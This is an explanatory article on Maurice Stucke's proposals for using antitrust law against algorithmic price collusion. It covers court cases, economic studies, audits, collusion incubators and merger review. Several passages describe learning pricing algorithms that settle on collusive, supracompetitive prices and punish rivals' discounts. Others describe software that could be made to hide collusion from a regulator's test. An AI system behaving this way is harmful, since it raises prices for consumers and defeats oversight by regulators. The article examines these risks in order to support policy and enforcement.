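# Maurice Stucke's proposals for antitrust enforcement against algorithmic and AI-driven harms

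## The harms Stucke describes and why he thinks antitrust law misses them

Maurice Stucke is a law professor at the University of Tennessee who writes on competition policy in digital markets. Since 2015 he and Ariel Ezrachi, of Oxford, have argued that pricing software can raise prices without any agreement that antitrust law forbids. They made the argument at length in the book *Virtual Competition* (2016), and in 2017 they wrote a report on it for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy. Stucke's later work, including *Breaking Away* (2022), deals more with personal data and privacy.

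*Written Testimony of Maurice E. Stucke* (Stucke, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee about competition in housing markets, describes three possible policy approaches. Under the narrow approach, agencies ask whether the conduct breaks existing antitrust law and whether they could detect, prove and remedy it. A slightly broader approach adds other powers, chiefly merger review. The broader ecosystem approach also includes privacy law, consumer protection and AI policy. Stucke had described the same three approaches four months earlier in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. There he expressed concern about high prices and also about automated bureaucracies that deny people insurance or a job when nobody inside the organisation can explain or correct the decision.

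Stucke wants all three approaches used together. He goes beyond the narrow one because he believes current law misses several ways software can make people pay more.

### What Section 1 reaches

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they require an agreement between separate parties. Under the per se rule, which covers price-fixing agreements between competitors (horizontal agreements), courts condemn the conduct outright. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires a full inquiry into the conduct's effects. These include vertical agreements, which are between firms at different levels of a supply chain. Stucke considers the rule of reason costly and unpredictable, and several Supreme Court justices have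 also complained about it. A plaintiff therefore needs an agreement to bring a Section 1 case, and the case is hard to manage unless that agreement is horizontal.

The easy case for antitrust law is a cartel that uses software to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon Marketplace, where the sellers had agreed to use particular algorithms to coordinate their prices. Section 1 plainly applies because the sellers made an agreement. Software may make such an agreement harder to detect, but Stucke treats that as a problem of proof rather than a defect in the law.

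A hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors (the spokes) connect through one common party (the hub), such as a shared pricing vendor, is less simple. Enforcers can handle it when the spokes know what they are joining, and Stucke gives two European examples. In one, an online booking system told travel agents that it would cap their discounts at 3 per cent and then changed its software to enforce the cap. The EU's top court held in 2016 that agents who knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. In the other, Spain's competition authority fined estate agents and the designer of a listing system that accepted a property only if the agent charged at least 4 per cent commission. In the United States, a per se violation requires an agreement among the spokes themselves, which courts call the rim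 of the wheel. Without it, there are only separate contracts with the hub. Uber sets fares for its drivers, which raises the same question of whether each driver agrees only with Uber or the drivers also agree with one another through it.

In tacit collusion, also called conscious parallelism, rivals keep prices high by watching and anticipating one another, without agreeing to do so. The Supreme Court has called this "not in itself unlawful". Meher Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) describes a textbook case in which plaintiffs accused four of the nine petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The court had no evidence of an express agreement, and it pointed out that each station could easily see the others' prices and raise its own to match.

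Algorithmic tacit collusion is the same behaviour carried out or stabilised by pricing software. It works mostly through speed. A seller profits from a price cut until rivals match it, so if their software responds within seconds, the seller gains almost nothing and is left with a lower price. Ezrachi and Stucke infer that software can spread tacit collusion to markets where human managers could not sustain it, perhaps with as many as eight rivals. They distinguish two versions. In the "Predictable Agent" version, programmers write a rule that reacts to competitors' prices. In the "Digital Eye" version, a learning algorithm is given only the goal of maximising profit and learns that price wars are unprofitable. On Stucke's reading, Section 1 covers neither version because there is no agreement.

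Secondary tacit collusion is Ezrachi and Stucke's term for tacit collusion among the vendors of pricing software rather than among the sellers who use it. Suppose dozens of sellers buy their pricing from a handful of competing vendors. If each vendor can see the prices that the others recommend and respond quickly, each may learn that recommending a discount only starts a price war that leaves its own clients worse off. The vendors then collude tacitly instead of competing for sales on their clients' behalf, and prices rise among all their clients, even in a market with far too many sellers for them to collude tacitly on their own. Stucke suspects that rental software may work this way, with landlords divided between RealPage and its rival Yardi. A plaintiff in such a case has no agreement to point to, either among the sellers or among the vendors.

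Unlike all of these, behavioural discrimination requires only one firm. It means using personal data to get each person to buy more, at the highest price that person will pay. Section 1 does not cover it because there is no agreement between firms. Stucke also doubts that more competition would help. He argues that rivals offering ad-funded services compete to hold and manipulate attention, and cites TikTok's growth as an example. His remedies for this harm therefore come from privacy and consumer law.

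### The Las Vegas hotels

Stucke's fullest illustration concerns hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, several of which were defendants in a class action when he testified. He asks the senators to imagine that one hotel licenses pricing software from Rainmaker to increase its profits, without being told or expecting that its rivals will do the same. A second and a third hotel then sign up because the software is efficient. Each new client gives Rainmaker more data, which improves its forecasts, and its recommendations set prices for a larger share of the Strip's rooms. It can then give less and less weight to the hotels that remain outside. Those hotels see their rivals' profits and find it hard to forgo similar gains, while competing software firms find it harder to enter. Eventually more than 90 per cent of the hotels use Rainmaker, and its price is in effect the market price.

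It is unclear at which step a series of vertical contracts becomes a horizontal conspiracy. The first hotel cannot have colluded with rivals who were not yet clients. The second and third may not have colluded either, if competition from the remaining hotels still held prices down. If a court finds that the contracts ended in a conspiracy, it must decide whether to hold the early adopters, the late adopters, or all of them liable. The early adopters will say that they neither wanted nor foresaw what the others did.

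Stucke admits that the law is a little more flexible than the puzzle suggests. In *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 case about film distributors, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy although the parties had not acted simultaneously. Each distributor knew that the others had been invited and that the plan required everyone's participation, and each then renewed the arrangement. Stucke also pointed to the sharing of confidential data. A hotel would not ordinarily give such data to a vendor that might use it to help rivals undercut the hotel, so if all the hotels do so continuously, that can count as evidence of a common understanding. If the vendor uses only public information, he expected that plaintiffs would be left to challenge each contract under the rule of reason.

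The real case went worse for the plaintiffs than that. FindLaw's text of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court's 15 August 2025 decision in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* shows that the facts closely followed the hypothetical. Cendyn had bought Rainmaker in 2019. In late 2004, Caesars began using the software that became the product at issue. Wynn followed in 2008, Treasure Island by around 2010, and two others by 2014. A district court found no plausible agreement among the hotels, and the plaintiffs dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, had raised room prices and deserved at least a rule-of-reason inquiry.

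The Ninth Circuit also rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the hotels' licences for pricing software restrained trade. The licences were not horizontal agreements, because a hotel and a software firm do not compete. The judges did not consider them vertical either, because software is not an input to a hotel room; they compared the vendor to a tax adviser. They treated the licences as ordinary sales contracts that did not restrain trade in hotel rooms. The hotels could reject any recommendation and still had reason to undercut one another, much as they would if they had all bought the same market research. The comparison with market research is weak, because the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels accepted the recommended price 90 per cent of the time, and few firms follow a survey that closely. The court left open whether giving a vendor binding control over prices would restrain trade.

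The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It objected that the panel had created a class of agreements exempt from the rule of reason, contrary to a 1918 Supreme Court precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

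So Stucke was right that plaintiffs could allege a shared algorithm and higher prices and still lose. But he expected them to fail during an expensive inquiry, and they never reached one. The decision is also weaker evidence about his main puzzle than it seems. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the court did not rule on the hub-and-spoke theory, because the plaintiffs had dropped it. They had also alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn confidential data, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data in pricing for another. The judges said in a footnote that an allegation of sharing might have changed their analysis.

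Plaintiffs in New Jersey did make that allegation, about the same software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, decided on 29 July 2026, a different federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived their claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room prices through Cendyn. The complaint described a single algorithm that used every hotel's private, real-time prices and occupancy. It also said that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. That is odd for casinos, because cheap rooms attract gamblers. The judges could think of no explanation other than collusion.

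The Third Circuit also addressed Stucke's question about timing. The hotels had adopted the software at various dates between 2004 and 2018, and the trial judge had counted this against the plaintiffs. The Third Circuit focused on the fact that the hotels kept feeding the software data and taking its prices once all of them were using it. The court said in a footnote that the date each hotel signed up might be irrelevant, or might affect only the weight of the evidence. On that reasoning, an early adopter would be responsible for continuing to use the software after it understood what the system had become, which is close to the logic of *Interstate Circuit*. The ruling concerns only whether the complaint is plausible, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove that Cendyn pools any data.

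Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees a consensus forming that claims of a horizontal agreement tend to survive if competitors pool confidential information for the algorithm to use, and tend to fail otherwise. If that holds, the hub-and-spoke gap is narrower than Stucke's worked example implies, and it lies roughly where he said the difficulty would be greatest, with vendors that use only public information. The decisions do not address tacit collusion between separate algorithms.

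### How often does it happen?

How much the remaining gap matters depends on how often software raises prices without an agreement. Stucke relies on two field studies, which he cites as 2021 working papers.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software, separating local monopolies from stations with competitors nearby. Stucke reports that margins rose by 11 per cent on average at stations with competitors, while the change at monopoly stations was small and not statistically significant. In duopolies, margins did not change on average when only one station adopted the software, but they rose gradually, by nearly 38 per cent, when both did.

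The comparison with monopolies is the best feature of this design, because if the software merely helped stations to forecast demand or cut costs, one would expect a lone station to benefit too. The gradual rise also fits algorithms that need time to learn. Stucke goes further and classes the result as probable secondary tacit collusion, but the evidence for this is thinner. Several vendors served the German market, and the researchers did not track which vendor each station used. Two neighbouring stations with the same vendor would be a hub-and-spoke case, which cannot be distinguished from tacit collusion using margins alone.

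Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi followed about 2,800 popular products for a little over two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Sellers there used at least six different providers of pricing software, so a single hub cannot explain the price effects they found. They measured the price in the "Buy Box", the offer the site shows by default. For products with three to five sellers, one algorithmic seller made very little difference, but two raised the price by 4 per cent. The increase was smaller with six to eight sellers. With nine or more, algorithmic sellers lowered prices significantly. Stucke calls this good news and asks for more research on where the threshold lies, especially for secondary tacit collusion, in which a few vendors might supply the pricing software for dozens of sellers.

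Other economists give reasons to expect less collusion. The Third Circuit cites Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who showed in 2019 that better forecasts can make collusion harder to sustain, because a firm that knows when customers will pay a high price has more to gain by undercutting its rivals then. Sethi cites 2024 work on apartment rents by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, who point to efficiency gains when software makes prices respond faster to demand. That faster response can also raise prices after firms adopt the software, without any collusion.

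The best-known evidence that algorithms can learn to collude on their own comes from simulation. Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two learning agents set prices against each other in a simple model market, and over thousands of rounds the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, which shows that collusion can happen without communication. Real sellers, however, face changing demand, new entrants and rivals who replace their software, and Sethi notes that the legal arguments about this scenario are so far only anticipatory. Evidence from petrol sales in one country and from a single online marketplace is enough to take the problem seriously in markets with few sellers, but it cannot show how common the problem is across an economy.

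### Remedies within existing law

Stucke offers Congress two suggestions within the narrow approach. One is to endorse the use of Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act against algorithmic collusion. Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement, and in 2022 the FTC announced a broad reading of it. Stucke doubts that judges will accept this because of *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeals court decision about parallel conduct in a market with few sellers. The court held that without a tacit agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent, legitimate business reason for the conduct.

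The first serious test of the idea is the FTC's case against Amazon. Part of it concerns Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm that Amazon no longer uses. According to Sethi's summary of the complaint, Nessie predicted whether the rival store with the lowest price would follow if Amazon raised its own. If Nessie predicted that the rival would follow, Amazon raised the price. If the rival then didn't follow, the algorithm reversed the increase. The FTC alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in net profit between 2016 and 2018, and that Amazon switched Nessie off during periods of closer regulatory scrutiny.

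Judge John Chun, in Washington state, let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed some claims brought by states, in an order unsealed in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to Sethi, Chun treated the Nessie algorithm as Amazon's unilateral conduct, which Section 5 can reach only with proof of anticompetitive intent. In March 2025 the court permanently dismissed the New Jersey and Pennsylvania claims over what Law360 calls Amazon's "price hike project". The trial was originally due in October 2026 but has been moved to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

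Nessie is a favourable case for Stucke's proposal because it was designed to lead prices upward, and turning it on and off according to regulators' attention would be good evidence of intent. A shop that buys a self-learning program to save staff time leaves no such evidence. It has a legitimate reason for the purchase, and nobody meant to collude. The FTC would probably lose a case against the shop under *Ethyl*, and congressional endorsement would change that only if Congress also removed the requirement of intent or oppressiveness. Stucke does not say whether it should. Sethi objects that private parties cannot sue under Section 5, so relying on it would leave enforcement to the FTC alone, even though private plaintiffs were the first to bring most of the algorithmic pricing cases.

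Stucke also suggests replacing the rule of reason with clearer presumptions for certain vertical restraints. A plaintiff who proved specified facts would then win unless the defendant could justify the conduct, which would remove much of the cost and uncertainty. He suggested this before *Gibson*, and that decision complicates the drafting. If a pricing licence is not a vertical restraint, a presumption about vertical restraints would not cover it, and Congress would have to name such licences expressly.

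Sethi thinks none of this legislation is necessary, because algorithmic tacit collusion already counts as an agreement under Section 1. Courts tolerate ordinary tacit collusion for two reasons. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, since independent firms also react alike to a change in costs. There is also no sensible remedy, since a judge can hardly order a petrol station to ignore a rival's posted prices, or set the station's prices for it. Sethi argues that neither problem applies to software, because experts can test an algorithm for collusive behaviour, and a court can forbid the collusive feature while still letting the firm use pricing software and public prices. On this view, choosing an avoidable, collusive design is the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into what the case law calls a tacit agreement.

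Sethi proposes a separate test for each scenario. For a programmed rule, experts would search the code for instructions that tie the price to rivals' reactions. They would run a learning algorithm in a simulated market to see whether it settles into rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. For a shared vendor, a court would ask whether the average price its clients charge rises as more firms subscribe.

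If courts accepted this, most of the gap Stucke describes would close without a new statute, and private plaintiffs could sue. So far they have not. The Ninth Circuit in *Gibson* repeated that consciously parallel conduct is lawful, and the Third Circuit based its finding of a plausible agreement largely on the exchange of confidential data, which Sethi regards as unnecessary. The test for shared vendors is also the least convincing of the three. Better forecasting could raise average prices as adoption spreads when demand is strong, so the test would need a way to separate that effect from collusion. The other two tests require access to the code or a working copy of the algorithm, and the New Jersey plaintiffs had to win an appeal before they could ask for either.

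## Audits, sandboxes and compliance by design for pricing algorithms

Unlike the New Jersey plaintiffs, an agency with the power to inspect pricing software would not have to win an appeal first. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) discuss four easily confused ideas in *Algorithmic Collusion*, their note for the OECD. An audit is an agency's examination of one firm's algorithm, and the sandbox is the closed test environment in which the agency runs it. Compliance by design is a duty on firms to build legal limits into their software before they use it. The collusion incubator is a simulation of a whole market and is not used to judge any firm.

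### Auditing an algorithm

In an audit, the agency would ask whether a firm designed its algorithm to change how the market works. It would run the algorithm in a sandbox and observe its effects. Ezrachi and Stucke compare this to merger review, in which an agency also has to predict harm. They propose audits tentatively ("One answer may involve auditing the algorithm") and write more about the problems with audits than about the proposal itself.

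The algorithm a firm submits for an audit may not be the one that sets its prices next month. This can happen without cheating, because a learning algorithm keeps changing as it processes new data, but a firm could also give an approved algorithm a different goal. Auditors would have a great many algorithms to check, the work takes rare expertise, and firms will claim commercial secrecy. Auditors also need a competitive price to compare the results with, and if every seller in a market uses pricing software, there is no software-free market to show what that price would be.

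Neural networks make pricing algorithms harder to audit, as Nazzini and Henderson (2024) explain in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”*. A network passes data through layers of simple units, each of which works from a weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts the weights. The values in the middle layers may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. An auditor can see the price that comes out but often cannot tell which inputs mattered most. Ezrachi and Stucke think auditing such networks "may prove futile".

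That objection is stronger against reading an algorithm than against running it. An auditor with a sandbox needs to know only that the software punishes a price cut, not why. But Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out a weakness of sandboxes in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Pricing software takes in so much data that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the real market may be quite unlike the simulated one. A firm could also hide the collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. A clean result therefore shows only that the algorithm did not collude under the conditions tested.

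Michal Gal (2023) reviews the proposed solutions in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* and raises the further legal objection that finding tacit collusion does not make it illegal. Ezrachi and Stucke assume, in discussing audits, that the law already forbids algorithmic tacit collusion. If it does not, an agency could complete a perfect audit and have no law to enforce. Gal also warns against making algorithms transparent to everyone, because a competitor who can read a rival's algorithm may be able to coordinate with it at once.

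Ezrachi and Stucke have since become less enthusiastic about audits. In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020), they write that identifying, auditing or monitoring algorithms "may be expensive and illusive", and they leave audits out of their recommendations.

In *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement*, Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) uses "sandbox" differently, to mean a live trial. A firm applies to the competition authority and then uses its algorithm on real customers for a limited time, while a team of technical experts, economists and lawyers watches. In return, the authority might grant immunity from fines, or the law might limit private lawsuits over what happens during the trial. The model comes from financial regulation, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses such trials for new technology.

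A live trial avoids the problem of artificial inputs because the rivals and customers are real. Van Cleynenbreugel says the authority must decide in advance, among other things, who may enter, how it will measure harm, and what happens to the firm's liability afterwards. Two other problems also seem serious. Customers might pay collusive prices during the trial and have nobody to sue, and a firm that suspects its own software of colluding has little reason to apply.

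### Compliance by design

Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that shifting the burden to firms might solve some of the problems with audits. Firms would follow an industry code of practice when designing their algorithms, and random inspections "perhaps could increase deterrence and compliance". Their one short paragraph on this idea does not say what the code would contain. They also warn that firms are moving to more complex software, which inspectors will find harder to check. In 2020 they asked whether companies should have an affirmative duty to program their computers not to collude tacitly, but they did not include such a duty in their recommendations.

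In an article for ProMarket, Daryl Lim proposes that firms declare their pricing algorithms to the authorities, much as US law already makes companies report large mergers. A firm that used an opaque algorithm might have to explain conduct that looked collusive, where the agency would otherwise have to prove collusion. Lawyers would have to make sure their clients review how they exchange information. Lim would also let courts count algorithmic pricing as evidence of an agreement, but only if rivals used similar algorithms when better ones were available, or made their algorithms or data easier for each other to observe.

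Most of this concerns disclosure and proof rather than design. Lim quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who said that firms must build pricing algorithms so that they cannot collude. The most obvious way to do that is to make the software ignore rivals' prices, but Lim rejects this because it runs counter to rational market behaviour, which leaves an engineer who wants to comply still not knowing what to build.

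Calvano and colleagues, whose simulations showed algorithms learning to collude, have proposed that a regulator approve each algorithm before use and forbid pricing rules that predictably lead to coordinated prices. They also found that algorithms price competitively if they have no record of past prices or give no weight to future profits, so a rule could at least specify those conditions. Gal replies that such a rule is hard to write because the result of any test depends on how many rivals the tester assumes and what software those rivals use. The regulator might have to repeat the test whenever the market changed, and firms would hesitate to invest in software that might become illegal.

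Gal's more basic objection is that firms have good reasons to look at rivals' prices. A firm considering a better product wants to know how much more than its competitors it could charge, and a rival's price rise may be the first sign that demand is growing. Economists cannot say how much weight an algorithm should give to rivals' prices, and Gal asks whether a weight of one half would be lawful. Hiding the prices may not work either, because an algorithm can infer a good deal about its rivals from its own sales. She concludes that it may be best to leave the code alone until there are better models, except when firms teach an algorithm strategies for coordination or give it a target price to coordinate on.

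Sethi, by contrast, thinks a court can forbid the collusive feature and leave the rest of the software in place. Gal's view is more convincing for learning algorithms, which may have no separate feature to remove. Sethi's works better for programmed rules, because an inspector can find an instruction that matches the market leader's price increases and punishes rivals that don't, and the firm can delete it. A code of practice limited to such instructions would miss a lot, but engineers could follow it.

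Firms may also know more about their learning algorithms than the black-box objection implies. Ezrachi and Stucke cite the economist Ai Deng, who noted that the algorithms in Calvano's experiments needed 850,000 rounds on average to learn to collude. That many rounds take less than a minute of computing time, but would take 97 years in a shop that changed its prices every hour. Firms will therefore probably train their software offline first, where they can see whether it colludes. A duty to run that check and keep the results would be more specific than a general duty to design software well, though the check would have the same limits as any simulation.

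### The collusion incubator

The incubator is the idea Ezrachi and Stucke hold most firmly. They proposed it in 2017, while admitting it was imperfect, and still called it a "key tool" in 2020.

The agency would begin by examining the pricing algorithms available in an industry and collecting data on the market. It would then run its own algorithms alongside the industry's until the simulated responses matched the real ones. It could then change one condition at a time and see whether tacit collusion became more or less stable. For example, it might add a new firm, add one that puts less weight on future profits, or slow down price changes. The agency could also use the results to judge mergers.

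The agency can learn from an imperfect simulation because it is not accusing anyone. Ezrachi and Stucke concede that the simulation would be fairly static and miss later changes in the market and the software. The agency would also need some of the same code and data that firms would be reluctant to give an auditor.

Ezrachi and Stucke say that some scholars, including Calvano, have taken up the suggestion of an incubator. In Calvano's experiments, two algorithms choosing among up to 100 prices colluded in more than 60 per cent of cases. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other reacted and made the cut unprofitable, and both then returned to the higher price. Three algorithms also learned to collude. But these experiments used an invented market, while the incubator is meant to copy a real one. The agency work that Ezrachi and Stucke list in 2020 is of a different kind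 and includes a joint French and German research project and a data analytics unit in Australia.

Ezrachi and Stucke suggest several measures that an agency could test in an incubator. One group of measures would hide prices from sellers but leave them visible to buyers. They have some evidence that visibility matters. After Chile made petrol stations post their prices on a government website in 2012, margins rose by 10 per cent on average, although they rose least, and sometimes fell, where drivers searched hardest for a good price. A similar German scheme raised petrol prices by 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents compared with a control group. For online markets, Ezrachi and Stucke imagine comparison sites that shoppers can read but pricing software cannot. They do not explain how a site would keep the software out, and they worry that a successful site might gain market power.

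Secret discounts would work in a similar way. A driver's app would tell nearby stations that the driver needs petrol, and each would send a quote that the others never see. The risk is behavioural discrimination, since a station that knows a lot about the driver can work out how small a discount it needs to offer. Small buyers could also pool their purchases into larger, less predictable orders, so that a single sale would be worth undercutting rivals to win.

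The most aggressive measures set one algorithm against another. Government software might send confusing signals to disrupt collusion, and shoppers might use buying algorithms. Ezrachi and Stucke expect the disruptive software to start an arms race and fear that buying algorithms could give buyers too much power. In Gal's more developed version of the disruptive algorithm, the government pays one supplier to charge less, so the others must follow or lose customers. She says this works only if the products are similar and the subsidised firm can serve many more customers, or at least appears able to.

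### Would a delay help?

Delay is the measure with the clearest record outside the laboratory. In a hypothetical town, each petrol station earns 10 cents a litre and sells 10,000 litres a day, for a daily profit of $1,000. One station cuts its price by 2 cents. If its rivals' software matches the cut within a second, drivers have no reason to switch, so the station sells the same 10,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earns $800.

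Now suppose the rivals must wait a day to match the cut, and the cheaper station sells an extra 6,000 litres. It sells 16,000 litres at 8 cents and earns $1,280, $280 more than before. On the second day its rivals match the price, and the station's profit falls to $800. If prices stay low, by the end of the third day the station is worse off than if it had never made the cut, so a one-day delay may be too short. Ezrachi and Stucke say only that a discounter could profit if the delay were long enough, and they hope it would also gain a reputation for low prices.

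A general delay would also stop sellers from offering discounts. Ezrachi and Stucke therefore consider delaying only price increases, but they note that this could hurt the firm it was supposed to help. In the example, the rivals would again match the station's cut within a second, and the station would be unable to raise its price back until the next day.

They name Austria as a place where sellers cannot match one another's prices more than once a day. According to Gal, Austria has the version of the rule that can backfire, under which petrol stations since 2009 have been free to cut prices immediately but have had to wait 24 hours before raising them. Gal reverses the idea in what she calls a thought exercise. A regulator that detected a collusive price would order one firm to keep charging it, while the others were free to undercut that firm and take its customers. If each of five firms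 were equally likely to be selected, and the selected firm stood to lose $1 million, each would face an expected loss of $200,000 and so have a reason to lower its price beforehand.

Western Australia offers a better test of a general delay. Under the Fuelwatch scheme, which began in 2001, petrol companies in Perth had to submit each station's price for the next day by 2 p.m. and keep to it for 24 hours, so a station that undercut its rivals kept its advantage for a full day. Ezrachi and Stucke cite Western Australia as an example of the remedy, but they do not try to reconcile this with a study they report earlier in the same note, in which David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that tacit collusion grew under Fuelwatch. After 2010, BP, the market leader, introduced price jumps on Thursdays, at first only at a majority of its own stations. Its competitors followed at different speeds, and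 within two years the Thursday jump was the focal point for prices across the market.

Besides imposing a delay, Fuelwatch published every station's price for the next day, and a single fixed price per day probably made BP's signals easier to read. The study therefore does not show that the delay caused the collusion. The delay may even have slowed it, since the companies took 12 years from the start of the scheme to reach a stable collusive pattern. But it did not stop six companies from colluding tacitly when they could see one another's prices. Before copying the scheme, an agency should find out what a delay does when sellers cannot see one another's prices, and an incubator would be well suited to that.

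### An audit that uses sales records

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that requires neither the source code nor a sandbox. The algorithm records data in normal use, and the auditor calculates the seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing the prices it charged with other ones. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed at what they were. In the petrol example, a station that keeps its price up only because it fears retaliation has a regret of $280 a day, because a price cut would have earned that much more if its rivals had not changed their prices. A station that is competing has already taken such opportunities, so its regret is close to zero. The auditor also needs data on what other prices would have earned, and the researchers show how to adapt a good algorithm to collect this with little loss of performance.

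This answers most of the black-box objection. The auditor does not need to understand the network or know the competitive price in advance, and can repeat the test as the algorithm changes.

The test's weak point is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs, so it passes any seller whose prices would make sense at some plausible cost. Suppose the station behaves as if its petrol cost 5 cents a litre more than it does. Its apparent profit is then $500 at the current price and $480 after the cut, so keeping the price seems right and the station passes. Hartline and colleagues accept this gap, and a similar one for sellers who ignore information that would have led them to charge less, because they argue that a regulator cannot know what a seller is thinking. Their model also assumes that the seller's costs never change, which would be a problem for petrol.

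### What governments have adopted

Recent measures in the United States deal mainly with shared vendors and the data they pool. The best-known case involves RealPage, whose rent-setting software used private information about rents at nearby buildings. Lim reports that landlords accepted as many as 90 per cent of the software's recommendations. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement in November 2025.

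Under the proposed terms, RealPage's software may not use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. The company may train its models on such data only when the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms are close to compliance by design because they set limits on the software and provide someone to check them. They are easier to write than a general code because they mostly restrict the software's input data and bind only one company.

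California's AB 325, signed in October 2025 and effective from January 2026, applies to all industries. It forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The definition covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They still need an agreement or coercion, so the law does not cover two sellers whose separate algorithms learn to collude.

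A New York law signed in October 2025 bans landlords from setting rents with software that recommends prices based on data from several owners. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. Such a ban removes the need for audits, but it also eliminates whatever efficiency the software brings.

The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a federal bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in January 2025, comes closest to an audit. It would let the antitrust agencies require a firm to report how its pricing algorithm works and what data it uses, and it would forbid algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. A written report would help an agency enforce that ban, but it would reveal much less about what a neural network has learned to do. To find that out, the agency would still need to run the algorithm or analyse the firm's sales records.

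## Merger review for pricing software and for data

Ezrachi and Stucke turn to merger review for two reasons. An agency has to predict what a market will be like with one firm fewer, rather than show what an algorithm does, as it would in an audit. It can also ask a court to stop the deal before any harm occurs. They quote a US appeals court's 2001 statement that tacit coordination is feared in antitrust policy "even more than express collusion" because antitrust law cannot easily control it directly. An agency that cannot prosecute five sellers for matching one another's prices may still be able to block the merger that would reduce six sellers to five.

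### Which mergers Stucke would examine

For tacit collusion, Stucke would have an agency ask whether the market is concentrated and the products are very similar. The agency would check whether the firms' algorithms can track rivals' prices well enough to detect a discount, and whether rivals would match it fast enough to make it pointless. It would also ask how predictable those reactions are, since algorithms that interact often enough may learn to "decode" one another. It would then look for anyone who could disrupt coordination, such as a strong customer or a maverick (a firm that readily discounts).

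In his 2023 ProMarket article, Stucke suggested that agencies look at more 4-to-3, 5-to-4 and 6-to-5 mergers. In his later Senate testimony, he listed 5-to-4, 6-to-5 and 7-to-6 mergers instead. He does not explain the change, but the reason may be the Bol.com study he discusses in the testimony, which found higher prices with as many as eight sellers.

He would also have agencies reconsider conglomerate mergers, which join firms that do not compete with each other. When two airlines compete on many routes, one can punish the other's discount on one route by cutting fares on another. Ezrachi and Stucke add that an algorithm might find such links between products that look unrelated to a human manager.

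When vendors supply pricing software to competing firms, Stucke is mainly concerned with how a merger between the vendors would affect those firms' customers. If RealPage and Yardi wanted to merge, an agency conducting a conventional review would ask whether landlords would pay more for software. Stucke would have the agency also ask whether tenants would pay more rent, how many competitors already use the same vendor, and whether the merger would give the leading algorithm more data and more chances to experiment with higher prices. The merger may harm tenants by improving the algorithm, although merging firms usually present a better product as a benefit of the deal.

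Stucke would scrutinize the purchase of a maverick just as closely. In the ProMarket article, he is concerned about a buyer that is a leading firm in a market where all the leaders use the same vendor. His testimony focuses on the target, a maverick that uses no vendor's algorithm. He is concerned about losing such a firm, even if it is small, because its prices are the ones that shared software doesn't control.

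Stucke relies on the FTC to find these markets in advance. Unlike the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the FTC can compel firms to provide information for a general study of a market. Both agencies could then use the findings to challenge mergers they would previously have allowed in similar markets.

### Why one firm fewer matters

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard textbook model, which gives a simple reason to expect more collusion after a merger. Several identical firms sell the same product and share the monopoly profit equally. If one firm undercuts the others, it takes the whole market for one period, and then a permanent price war leaves every firm with zero profit. The discount factor is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, so a firm with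 a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar next period at 90 cents today.

Suppose six firms share a monopoly profit of $600 per period, so each earns $100, and their discount factor is 0.82. The $100 a period is worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about $556 in total. Undercutting brings in $600 at once, so collusion breaks down. If a merger leaves five equal firms, each earns $120 a period, which is worth about $667, and nobody undercuts. In general, *n* firms can sustain collusion if

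discount factor ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

| Merger | Where Stucke names it | Discount factor needed before | Needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 6 | Testimony | 0.86 | 0.83 |
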